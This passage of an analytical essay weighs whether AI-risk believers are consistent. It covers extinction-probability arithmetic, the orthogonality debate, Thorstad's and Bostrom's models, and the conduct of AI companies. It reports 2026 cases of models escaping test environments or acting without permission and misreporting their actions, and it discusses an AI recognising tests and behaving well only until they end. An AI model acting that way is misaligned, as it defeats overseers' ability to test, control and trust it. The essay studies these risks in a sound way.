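Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century. If it arrives, they think it has a 70% chance of bringing great benefit, a 20% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of leading to something else, such as a world much like ours with better medicine. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives the overall chances. The last column shows the overall chances for someone who agrees about everything except how likely superintelligence is.

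| Outcome | Chance if superintelligence arrives | Overall chance if its arrival is 80% likely | Overall chance if its arrival is 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great benefit | 70% | 56% | 3.5% |
| Extinction | 20% | 16% | 1% |
| Something else | 10% | 8% | 0.5% |
| No superintelligence | – | 20% | 95% |

Each person's overall probabilities add up to 100%, so both people are consistent. The one with the 80% forecast thinks a wonderful future is more likely than not and puts the chance of extinction at about one in six. A reporter who quoted the hope and the fear separately could easily make this person sound confused.

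If Becker is right that people have an inflated view of AI, they should lower their estimate of how likely superintelligence is. As the last column shows, this would make both utopia and extinction seem less likely to them. They would have been badly wrong about both, but not inconsistent. The same arithmetic may help explain why the safety researchers in Field's survey were both the most worried about AI and the most confident that existing methods could produce AGI.

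The table works only if each future belongs in one row, but some futures might belong in two. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. If such beings replaced us, Yudkowsky might count that as a great benefit, while Torres might count it as extinction. Two people could therefore make the same forecast and report very different values of P(doom).

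Yudkowsky's expectations are much more pessimistic than those in the table, but they are compatible with each other for a different reason. He thinks a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and hopes that one built after somebody solves alignment would bring a wonderful future. He could consistently give a 99% chance of extinction in the first case and a 90% chance of utopia in the second, because the two percentages apply to different machines.

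### What would be inconsistent?

Someone who gave a 90% chance to permanent utopia and a 90% chance to extinction, under the same conditions and over the same period, would be contradicting themselves. The contradiction depends on the utopia being permanent. A person could consistently be almost certain that AI will cure most diseases in the 2030s and almost certain that it will kill everyone in the 2050s.

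A speaker can also hide an inconsistency by giving each number to a different audience. An executive might tell investors that AI has a 90% chance of making everyone rich, and tell legislators that it has a 40% chance of killing everyone. At least one of those estimates is false, unless the two forecasts depend on different conditions.

A less obvious mistake is to assume that AI will rapidly improve at dangerous tasks but not at protective ones. If an AI can design a new virus, a similar system can probably help design a vaccine and detect the outbreak. A forecast that includes the virus but leaves medicine as it was in 2020 needs a reason for the difference. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they expect AI to understand biology well enough to end ageing but don't expect anyone to use that knowledge for weapons.

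There is sometimes good reason to expect protection to lag behind danger. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while defenders must stop every attempt. Vaccines need trials, factories and willing patients, and faster thinking does little to supply these. METR's finding that models do better on tasks with checkable answers offers some support for expecting alignment to lag too, because it is often easier to check that an AI has become more capable than that it has become trustworthy. Researchers could ask an AI to solve alignment, but they can't simply accept its solution if they don't yet trust it. These arguments apply to particular cases and don't justify leaving protection out of the forecast.

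Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found a similar connection between benefit and danger in stories about AI. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that machines will give them much longer lives, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work, but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their every desire, but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope that intelligent machines will give them power over others, but fear that the machines will rebel.

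In each pair, the hope and the fear concern the same ability, and Cave and Dihal argue that the difference is whether humans stay in control of it. An army of robots that can defeat any enemy is reassuring only as long as it obeys. So someone who expects AI to gain such an ability, but is unsure whether humans will control it, should feel both hope and fear.

But a pattern in stories is not evidence about what will happen. It could even support Becker's argument. If people have spent a century imagining machines as perfect servants or murderous rebels, they may find those endings easy to picture and give too little weight to duller ones. The person who gave "something else" only 10% in the table might find that number hard to defend.

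### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

The most serious logical objection is aimed at the argument for extinction itself. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it like this:

- **Singularity claim:** superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** an agent could have any goals, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.
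- **Conclusion:** building a superintelligence would put humanity's existence at risk.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow. The same mistake would let one argue that banks hold money, that a river has two banks, and that the river therefore holds money.

They argue that the singularity claim is about general intelligence, which covers the full range of human abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal set by somebody else. They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout.

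Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reconsider their goals, and someone raised to spend their life counting grains of sand might decide it was not worth doing. A superintelligence is supposed to be much better than people at nearly everything, so it should be able to reconsider its goals too. The orthogonality thesis then looks doubtful, because the machine might reject some goals after reflecting on them.

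Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human, isn't dangerous because it can only work out moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps asking which battles are worth fighting. They argue that a machine able to consider things beyond the game has general intelligence. They see no reason why a machine that could think of killing everyone to win at Go couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning.

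They still expect that a capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they acknowledge that they may have overlooked a sound version of the argument.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A machine that is very good at reaching its goals in the real world must understand people, money and off switches, because all of these can help or hinder it.

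Such a machine could also reflect on its goals, and Häggström asks what standard it would use. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It still has its old goal while it is deciding, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. By that standard, it would nearly always keep its goal. It would switch, however, if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did and offered a huge number of them in return.

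This also explains why the Go-playing machine might think of bribery but not of mercy. Häggström says the machine could certainly consider the statement that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement may be false. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that the statement is true and reply, "Yes, but so what".

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not discover that something else was more valuable than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which his critics doubt.

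Reflection could still save us if three disputed claims about ethics were all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that any such being who knows them will act on them. Häggström doubts this combination but gives it some chance, which he treats as a reason to lower the estimated risk, though not to zero. In the worked example, a 30% chance that morality would restrain any superintelligence would cut the overall risk of extinction from 16% to about 11%. Even that reduction may be too large, because the true morality might not favour us. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might turn human brains into something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

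Häggström's reply successfully rebuts the claim that the argument is invalid. He uses one sense of "intelligence" throughout, and he explains how a machine could think about ethics without becoming ethical. But the repaired argument proves less than people sometimes think. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence *could* have almost any goal. Justifying a 20% probability of a dangerous goal, let alone near-certainty, also requires evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals.

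The reply is also most convincing for a machine with one clear goal. A machine whose training had left it with several conflicting goals would have no single standard for judging a change to them, and might revise them as people revise theirs. Häggström discusses a related possibility, suggested to him by Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine's goals drift until they settle at one of a limited number of stable points. Engineers would then have to start the machine close enough to a good one for its goals to settle there.

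Refuting the two-premise argument would not refute every reason for alarm either. As Barnett and colleagues complain, AI safety has no standard argument for its critics to answer. The fear that a dictator will use an obedient superintelligence, for example, does not depend on the orthogonality thesis.

### Could a genius misread its orders?

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a simpler objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He ridicules the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause a disaster by misunderstanding its instructions. If someone told such a machine to end cancer, it would surely realise that they didn't want it to kill the patients.

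This is a good answer to stories in which AI behaves like a careless genie. It is a weaker answer to the argument that Yudkowsky and Häggström defend, because an AI could understand a goal without sharing it. A student who copies an essay to get the grade knows that the teacher wanted them to learn something. Similarly, a superintelligence might understand exactly what its makers meant but not pursue it, because training had given it some other goal. Greater intelligence would then help it predict their objections and get around them.

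Pinker himself argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a clever machine need not want to rule the world. He is right that intelligence alone does not produce ambition, but by the same reasoning it does not guarantee good intentions either.

His objection has some force against a different claim. If engineers can train an AI to care about doing what people mean, every improvement in its understanding should make it safer, and the genie problem should fade as models get better.

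Pinker also finds it odd that people could be clever enough to build such a machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Engineers do test their systems, and they can correct many of the faults they find in weaker ones. But a machine that could understand what its makers meant in Pinker's cancer example might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

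## Does high extinction risk make preventing extinction more valuable?

For someone who cares mainly about future generations, a high estimate of extinction risk can weaken the case for making extinction prevention a priority, even though people usually work harder to prevent a likely disaster than an unlikely one. If humanity faces grave danger in every century, it probably has a short future, and rescuing it from one danger saves only that short future. Members who think extinction is likely may therefore be evaluatively inconsistent, with risk estimates that undermine the priority they give to AI.

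### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

The best-known argument for prioritizing extinction prevention starts from how large the future could be. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It has about 10¹³ stars, and he assumed that 10 billion people could live around each. On these figures, every second's delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ a second.

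Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could hasten or delay settling them by only years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a ten-year delay wastes one hundred-millionth of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of the billion years on average, or 10 million years. Bostrom therefore wrote that a one-point cut would be worth a delay of over 10 million years to someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible.

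This argument depends far more on what the percentage point measures than on the exact population figures. Bostrom meant a one-point reduction in the risk that humanity never settles the stars. Reducing this century's extinction risk by one point achieves much less if another danger is likely to kill everyone in the next century or the one after.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this problem in *High risk, low reward*. He begins with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord, which assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r, and that every catastrophe causes human extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

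Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world's future, V[W], is therefore:

V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new series from the old one leaves r × V[W] = v(1 − r), so:

V[W] = v(1 − r)/r

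If extinction risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, where v is the value of a century like this one. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose that an action, X, cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. Multiplying the extra chance of survival by the value of surviving gives the value of the action:

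V[X] = fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out because, when r is higher, the action removes more danger but the future it protects is worth proportionally less. For example, if the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v. If the risk is 2%, the same cut raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v. The gain is 0.1v in both cases.

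The gain also can't exceed v, the value of a century of human life, because an action can at most eliminate the risk. That is still a great deal, but the limit makes it much harder to argue that preventing extinction beats every other cause. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth. In the simple model, it is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

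A higher estimate of the risk weakens the case for prevention if people measure the reduction in percentage points. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, but reducing it from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v, because survivors in the safer world can expect a future worth ten times as much. The right measure depends on the work. A treaty that prevented a tenth of all potentially fatal accidents would cut the risk by a fraction of its starting level. Destroying an asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting Earth would cut it by about one percentage point, however high the other risks were.

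Reducing the risk in later centuries as well helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, lowering it to 18% in every century gains about 0.56v, and even lowering it to 2% gains only 45v.

### What if the danger is temporary?

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. The time of perils hypothesis is the view that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. If the hypothesis is true and the period is short, preventing extinction can be enormously valuable after all.

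Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, but survival is now worth 10,000v instead of 5v. The gain is 200v, 2,000 times the gain in the simple model.

Thorstad also gives a general formula for a dangerous period that lasts N centuries:

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V(safe)

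Here V(safe) is the value of a future at the lower risk, which the simple formula puts at 9,999v if that risk is 0.01%. The first part of the sum is what the action gains during the dangerous period, and the second is what it gains afterwards. For a period of one century, these come to 0.02v and 199.98v. (In the main text of a draft of *High risk, low reward*, the left-hand side is V[W], but this is a slip. The appendix has V[X], and so does the earlier version, Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.)

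The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century. The figures for one century come from applying the formula, and the others are Thorstad's own.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

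A long dangerous period undermines the case for preventing extinction because humanity is unlikely to survive to the end of it. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on staying alive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

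The longtermist case for preventing extinction therefore combines pessimism about the present with optimism about the future. These beliefs are consistent, and most pessimists probably hold both. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but he also gives humanity about an even chance of never suffering one. He could not believe this if he expected the risk to stay at one in six every century. Thorstad also posted *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the Effective Altruism Forum. When a reader pointed out that the usual estimates cover only this century, Thorstad agreed that pessimists should probably believe in a time of perils.

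Preventing extinction could also remain a priority if the risk stayed high but the future became much more valuable. Thorstad considered cases in which each century is worth more than the last. If the hundredth century is worth 100 times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5v. If it is worth 10,000 times as much, the gain is 4.5v. Another reader of the post objected that an advanced civilisation could achieve more than a billion times as much in a century as people do now. If each century after the first ten were worth a billion v and the risk stayed at 20%, humanity would have only about an 11% chance of surviving those ten centuries, but the same cut would gain about ten million v.

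Thorstad replied that he had not considered growth that rises steeply and then levels off. This is a gap in his argument. But anyone who relies on such growth must believe that people will settle much of space while facing a one-in-five chance of extinction every century, and the population forecasts he cites show human numbers shrinking.

### Will the danger pass?

In a comment quoted in *Duration of the time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that extinction risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases. Settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth, and aligned AI could block misaligned AI.

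Thorstad doubts that the reasons that don't involve AI are good enough. Settlements in space would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. A superintelligence that had taken over Earth could presumably reach a colony on Mars. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who modelled how economic growth affects existential risk, argued that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad answers that they may not spend the money sensibly, and that safety research can create new dangers, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth, for example, could also push one towards it.

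In the 2022 version, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In the later paper, he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. This verdict is fairer, because a hypothesis can be true even if several arguments for it are weak.

He also leaves AI out, explaining in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. For AI-risk communities, this is the most important omission. One reader of his forum post suggested that humanity faces the danger of superhuman AI only once. If the first such system does not kill everyone, any hostile AI that comes later will have to defeat a rival that is at least as capable and has a head start. An aligned superintelligence could also help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

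This is the best reason for expecting the danger to pass, but the machine would have to keep the risk very low for a very long time. At a risk of 0.01% a century, humanity would survive for about a million years on average, and no institution has lasted even 10,000. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid progress would also create other problems faster than human institutions can handle them, such as who owns resources in space and what rights digital beings should have. Thorstad's footnote describes a version of the argument in which a single authority controls civilisation and manages every existential risk. If that authority turned out to be cruel, nobody could remove it, and that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

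In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad also doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. If he is right, superintelligence is less likely to kill everyone soon, but also less likely to end the time of perils.

Reducing extinction risk now can be very valuable even if the danger will probably persist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall from 20% to 0.01% per century after this one, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Surviving this century is then worth about 1,000v on average, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 20v. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a lasting state of safety, which would raise the gain to over 100v if the other assumptions stay the same. With only a 1% chance of safety, the gain would be about 2v.

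But averages can also mislead. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The average risk this century is about 10%, so cutting it by a tenth removes about one percentage point. The average value of survival is about 5,000v. Multiplying these gives a gain of 50v, which is 500 times too high. The cut gains 0.1v whether the risk is always high or always low, so its average gain is also 0.1v. The multiplication wrongly combines the danger of one possible world with the long future of the other. One commenter on Thorstad's post warned against "borrowing" in this way. For the priority on preventing extinction to make sense, the same world has to be dangerous now and safe later.

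### People who are alive now

Thorstad's objection does not affect anyone who mainly wants to stop AI from killing people who are already alive. The world has about eight billion people. If the risk of extinction is 20%, cutting it by a tenth saves 160 million people on average. If the risk is 2%, the same cut saves 16 million. For someone with these values, a higher risk does make prevention more valuable, however long humanity lasts afterwards. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today.

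But people alive today will also die of other causes, so they have much more to lose from delay than future generations do. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people must balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people will die of old age before technology can save them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this choice. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching now gives people a longer life on average than never launching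 if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If superintelligence left people with 1,400 years to live instead of 40, building it would increase their expected remaining lifespan at any extinction risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people had only 60 years left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In practice, a third option is to launch later, after researchers have made the system safer. Bostrom's formula balances the safety gained by waiting against the deaths that occur meanwhile. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If safety work reduces the risk by 1% of its current level each year, it is best to launch immediately. If it reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. If it halves the risk every year, the best delay is about four years, because most of the risk is gone by then.

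Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

Bostrom notes that in the simplest version of the model, x can also stand for the share of people whom the launch is expected to kill. The formula would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years. Most people would reject such a launch, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to the decision. Bostrom's later versions give less weight to extra years in an already long life, which tends to lengthen the best delay. He also says that his results do not support any particular policy without further argument.

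In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not argue for counting only existing people, but thought this view could be part of a more plausible one. His two papers reach different conclusions about delay because they count different people, so they are consistent.

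Anyone who wants a very long pause purely for the sake of people alive today has to answer Bostrom's calculation. They could argue that superintelligence would not extend life by much, that the risk is close to certain, as Yudkowsky believes, or that future generations matter too. But future generations justify a long delay only if humanity is likely to have a long or very large future, which Thorstad questions. A campaigner who answers Thorstad by considering only people alive today, and then answers Bostrom by appealing to future generations, therefore has to address Thorstad's objection again.

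## Do members act on what they say they believe?

Some of the people who warn that AI could kill everyone also run or fund the companies that build it. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres argues that nobody has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who fear it. Some members are also uneasy about this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, as saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong.

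### What the founders wrote

Shane Legg was worried about AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by saying that careful preparation for superintelligent machines might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In 2011 he wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He doesn't say in either text that fear was his reason for starting a company that aimed to create AGI. The communities' contribution is clearer in DeepMind's funding. Salon reports that Thiel invested $1.85 million after Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced of the danger, invested a year later.

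The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. The email became public only through their later legal dispute, so Altman did not write it as publicity, but he was writing to a rich man who already feared AI and whose support he wanted.

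Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explains the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He joined the field in 2014 hoping AI would speed up medical research, and by 2016 he was working on its risks. He came to believe that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. Amodei wrote this account five years after the founding, while running a company that had shares to sell, but it fits his work in 2016.

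Torres also thinks there would probably be no AGI race without these people. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". But Altman was partly teasing a critic, and Torres's claim goes too far. Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks did not depend on anyone's fear of extinction, and Google's researchers would probably have invented the transformer anyway. People who feared AI probably helped decide who would lead the race and made it start earlier, though nobody can say by how much.

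Someone can also cause a race without acting against their beliefs. Yudkowsky, for example, made AGI exciting to people who then built companies he opposes, which may be a terrible mistake. Tallinn is a harder case, because he funded both DeepMind and Anthropic and then signed a 2023 letter asking every laboratory to pause for six months. Musk signed it too and announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later. A person can want everyone to stop without wanting to stop alone, just as a government can arm itself while negotiating a disarmament treaty. But the same conduct would fit someone who wanted rivals to stop so that he could catch up.

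Fisher and Severini explain how sincere belief can produce a race to build AGI. People who are sure that AGI is coming, whether they welcome or dread it, have a strong reason to build it first. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Altman's email follows this reasoning. Someone who warns that superintelligence could give its owner control of the world also gives others a reason to build it, even if the warning is meant to frighten them away.

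### "Better us than them"

The usual defence is that if someone will build AGI anyway, it is better for a careful developer to build it first. Whether this is true depends on how much danger that developer adds by joining the race.

Suppose that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 10% if a careful company leads its development. If that company enters the race, it has a 30% chance of leading. Its entry lowers the overall risk to:

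0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the hurry adds 5 percentage points of risk, the total is 22%, and the company should have stayed out. The company breaks even at 3 points, which is the chance of leading multiplied by the risk that careful leadership removes. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Risk after entry, before racing is added | Racing risk at which entry stops helping |
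|---|---|---|
| As above | 17% | 3 points |
| The company has a 60% chance of leading | 14% | 6 points |
| Careful leadership lowers the risk only to 18% | 19.4% | 0.6 points |
| Rivals copy its methods, so their leadership carries an 18% risk | 15.6% | 4.4 points |

A company's founders are in a poor position to estimate these numbers, since most people think they are more careful than their competitors. Suppose three companies each add 2 points of racing risk, and each believes that it is the careful one and that its care will remove 3 points. Each then calculates that its own entry would lower the risk from 20% to 19%. If only one of them is right, the three entries together raise the risk to 23%.

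Events in 2026 suggest which assumptions are realistic. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September, so its chance of leading was evidently not negligible. But a leading company probably also adds more racing risk than a trailing one. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

It is less clear how much safer a careful leader would be. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Anthropic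 may have had better safeguards, but outsiders can't assume that the company with the more cautious reputation will always act more cautiously.

Amodei relies heavily on the idea in the table's last row, which he calls a "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own anecdote, but there is a public example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman then said OpenAI would do the same.

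Rivals don't always follow a careful company's example. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that when Anthropic refused the US military's terms earlier in 2026, the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. This supports the claim that if a careful company refuses to do something, someone else will do it. It also suggests that the company's example has little effect when a rival can win a large customer by ignoring it.

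In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objects to an earlier essay in which Amodei said that others would go ahead regardless. He thinks Amodei was committing himself to the race and ruling out most of what might stop it. The objection has force because Amodei heads a leading company, and treating the race as inevitable gives his competitors one more reason to continue it.

A founder who regrets entering the race might still have a good reason to stay. In the worked example, entry raised the risk from 20% to 22%. If the company now left and the extra 5 points of racing risk remained, the risk would rise to 25%. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That commitment would be a good test of his sincerity if he named the evidence that would convince him.

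### The disputes of 2026

Employees at the same companies have drawn different conclusions from similar fears. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that researchers left both Anthropic and OpenAI in February, citing ethical concerns in OpenAI's case. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). Marks, an insider quoted in another Fortune report (2026), said that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

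Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but this also made it more likely to carry on without permission.

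Giving up a planned product costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than another warning. But the cost was limited, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also had commercial reasons to avoid selling a model that misled its customers. Its pauses in training are more relevant to concerns about extinction. OpenAI says it stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and delayed some larger runs until late August. In September, another model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI stopped that run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system raised an alert, then suspended training of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

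The most serious report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), came out in November and drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and noted that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

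The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small fraction of either company's staff. But if the report is right, these people disagree with their employers and with one another, so their views can't be treated as one inconsistent belief. The report also shows why withholding a model only partly addresses the fear of losing control, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model also doesn't address the concern that it might escape during training.

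Critics can also explain the executives' warnings as self-interest. Karpf notes that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserved every company's position would suit the leader. That is a good reason not to let Amodei design the slowdown alone, but it is weak evidence about whether he is afraid.

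### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. Their main evidence includes the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also says the defendants "are not wrong" about the dangers.

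The lawsuit turns the charge of practical inconsistency into a legal argument that people who say their product might kill everyone should not be making it. The argument is most persuasive against a company that expects disaster and has no plan to prevent it. Amodei answers that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so he would deny that his warning is an admission of wrongdoing.

The quotations also vary more than the complaint suggests. It says the defendants put "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. The 25% it quotes from Amodei was his estimate of the chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* adds that he gave a 75% chance of things going well. Zuckerberg's concerns included misuse of AI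 and keeping humanity in control of superintelligence, but the quoted passage gives no odds. Altman said in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, and Salon's version of the remark contains a "sort of" that is missing from the complaint.

Legal incentives make such statements harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports in *Frontier AI employees alarmed* that Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity". But companies have a strong reason to list even remote dangers, because investors can sue over undisclosed risks. If the non-profits win, executives will have the opposite incentive and may stop saying in public what they still believe.

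### Pensions, children and jobs

Most members don't run companies, so critics look at how they live, such as whether they save for old age. Expecting AI to transform or end the world within 20 years is rarely reason enough to stop saving. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to extinction before they retire, a 30% chance to such abundance that savings won't matter, and a 50% chance to a fairly ordinary world. If their employer matches every contribution, doubling the money makes up for the 50% chance that it will be worthless.

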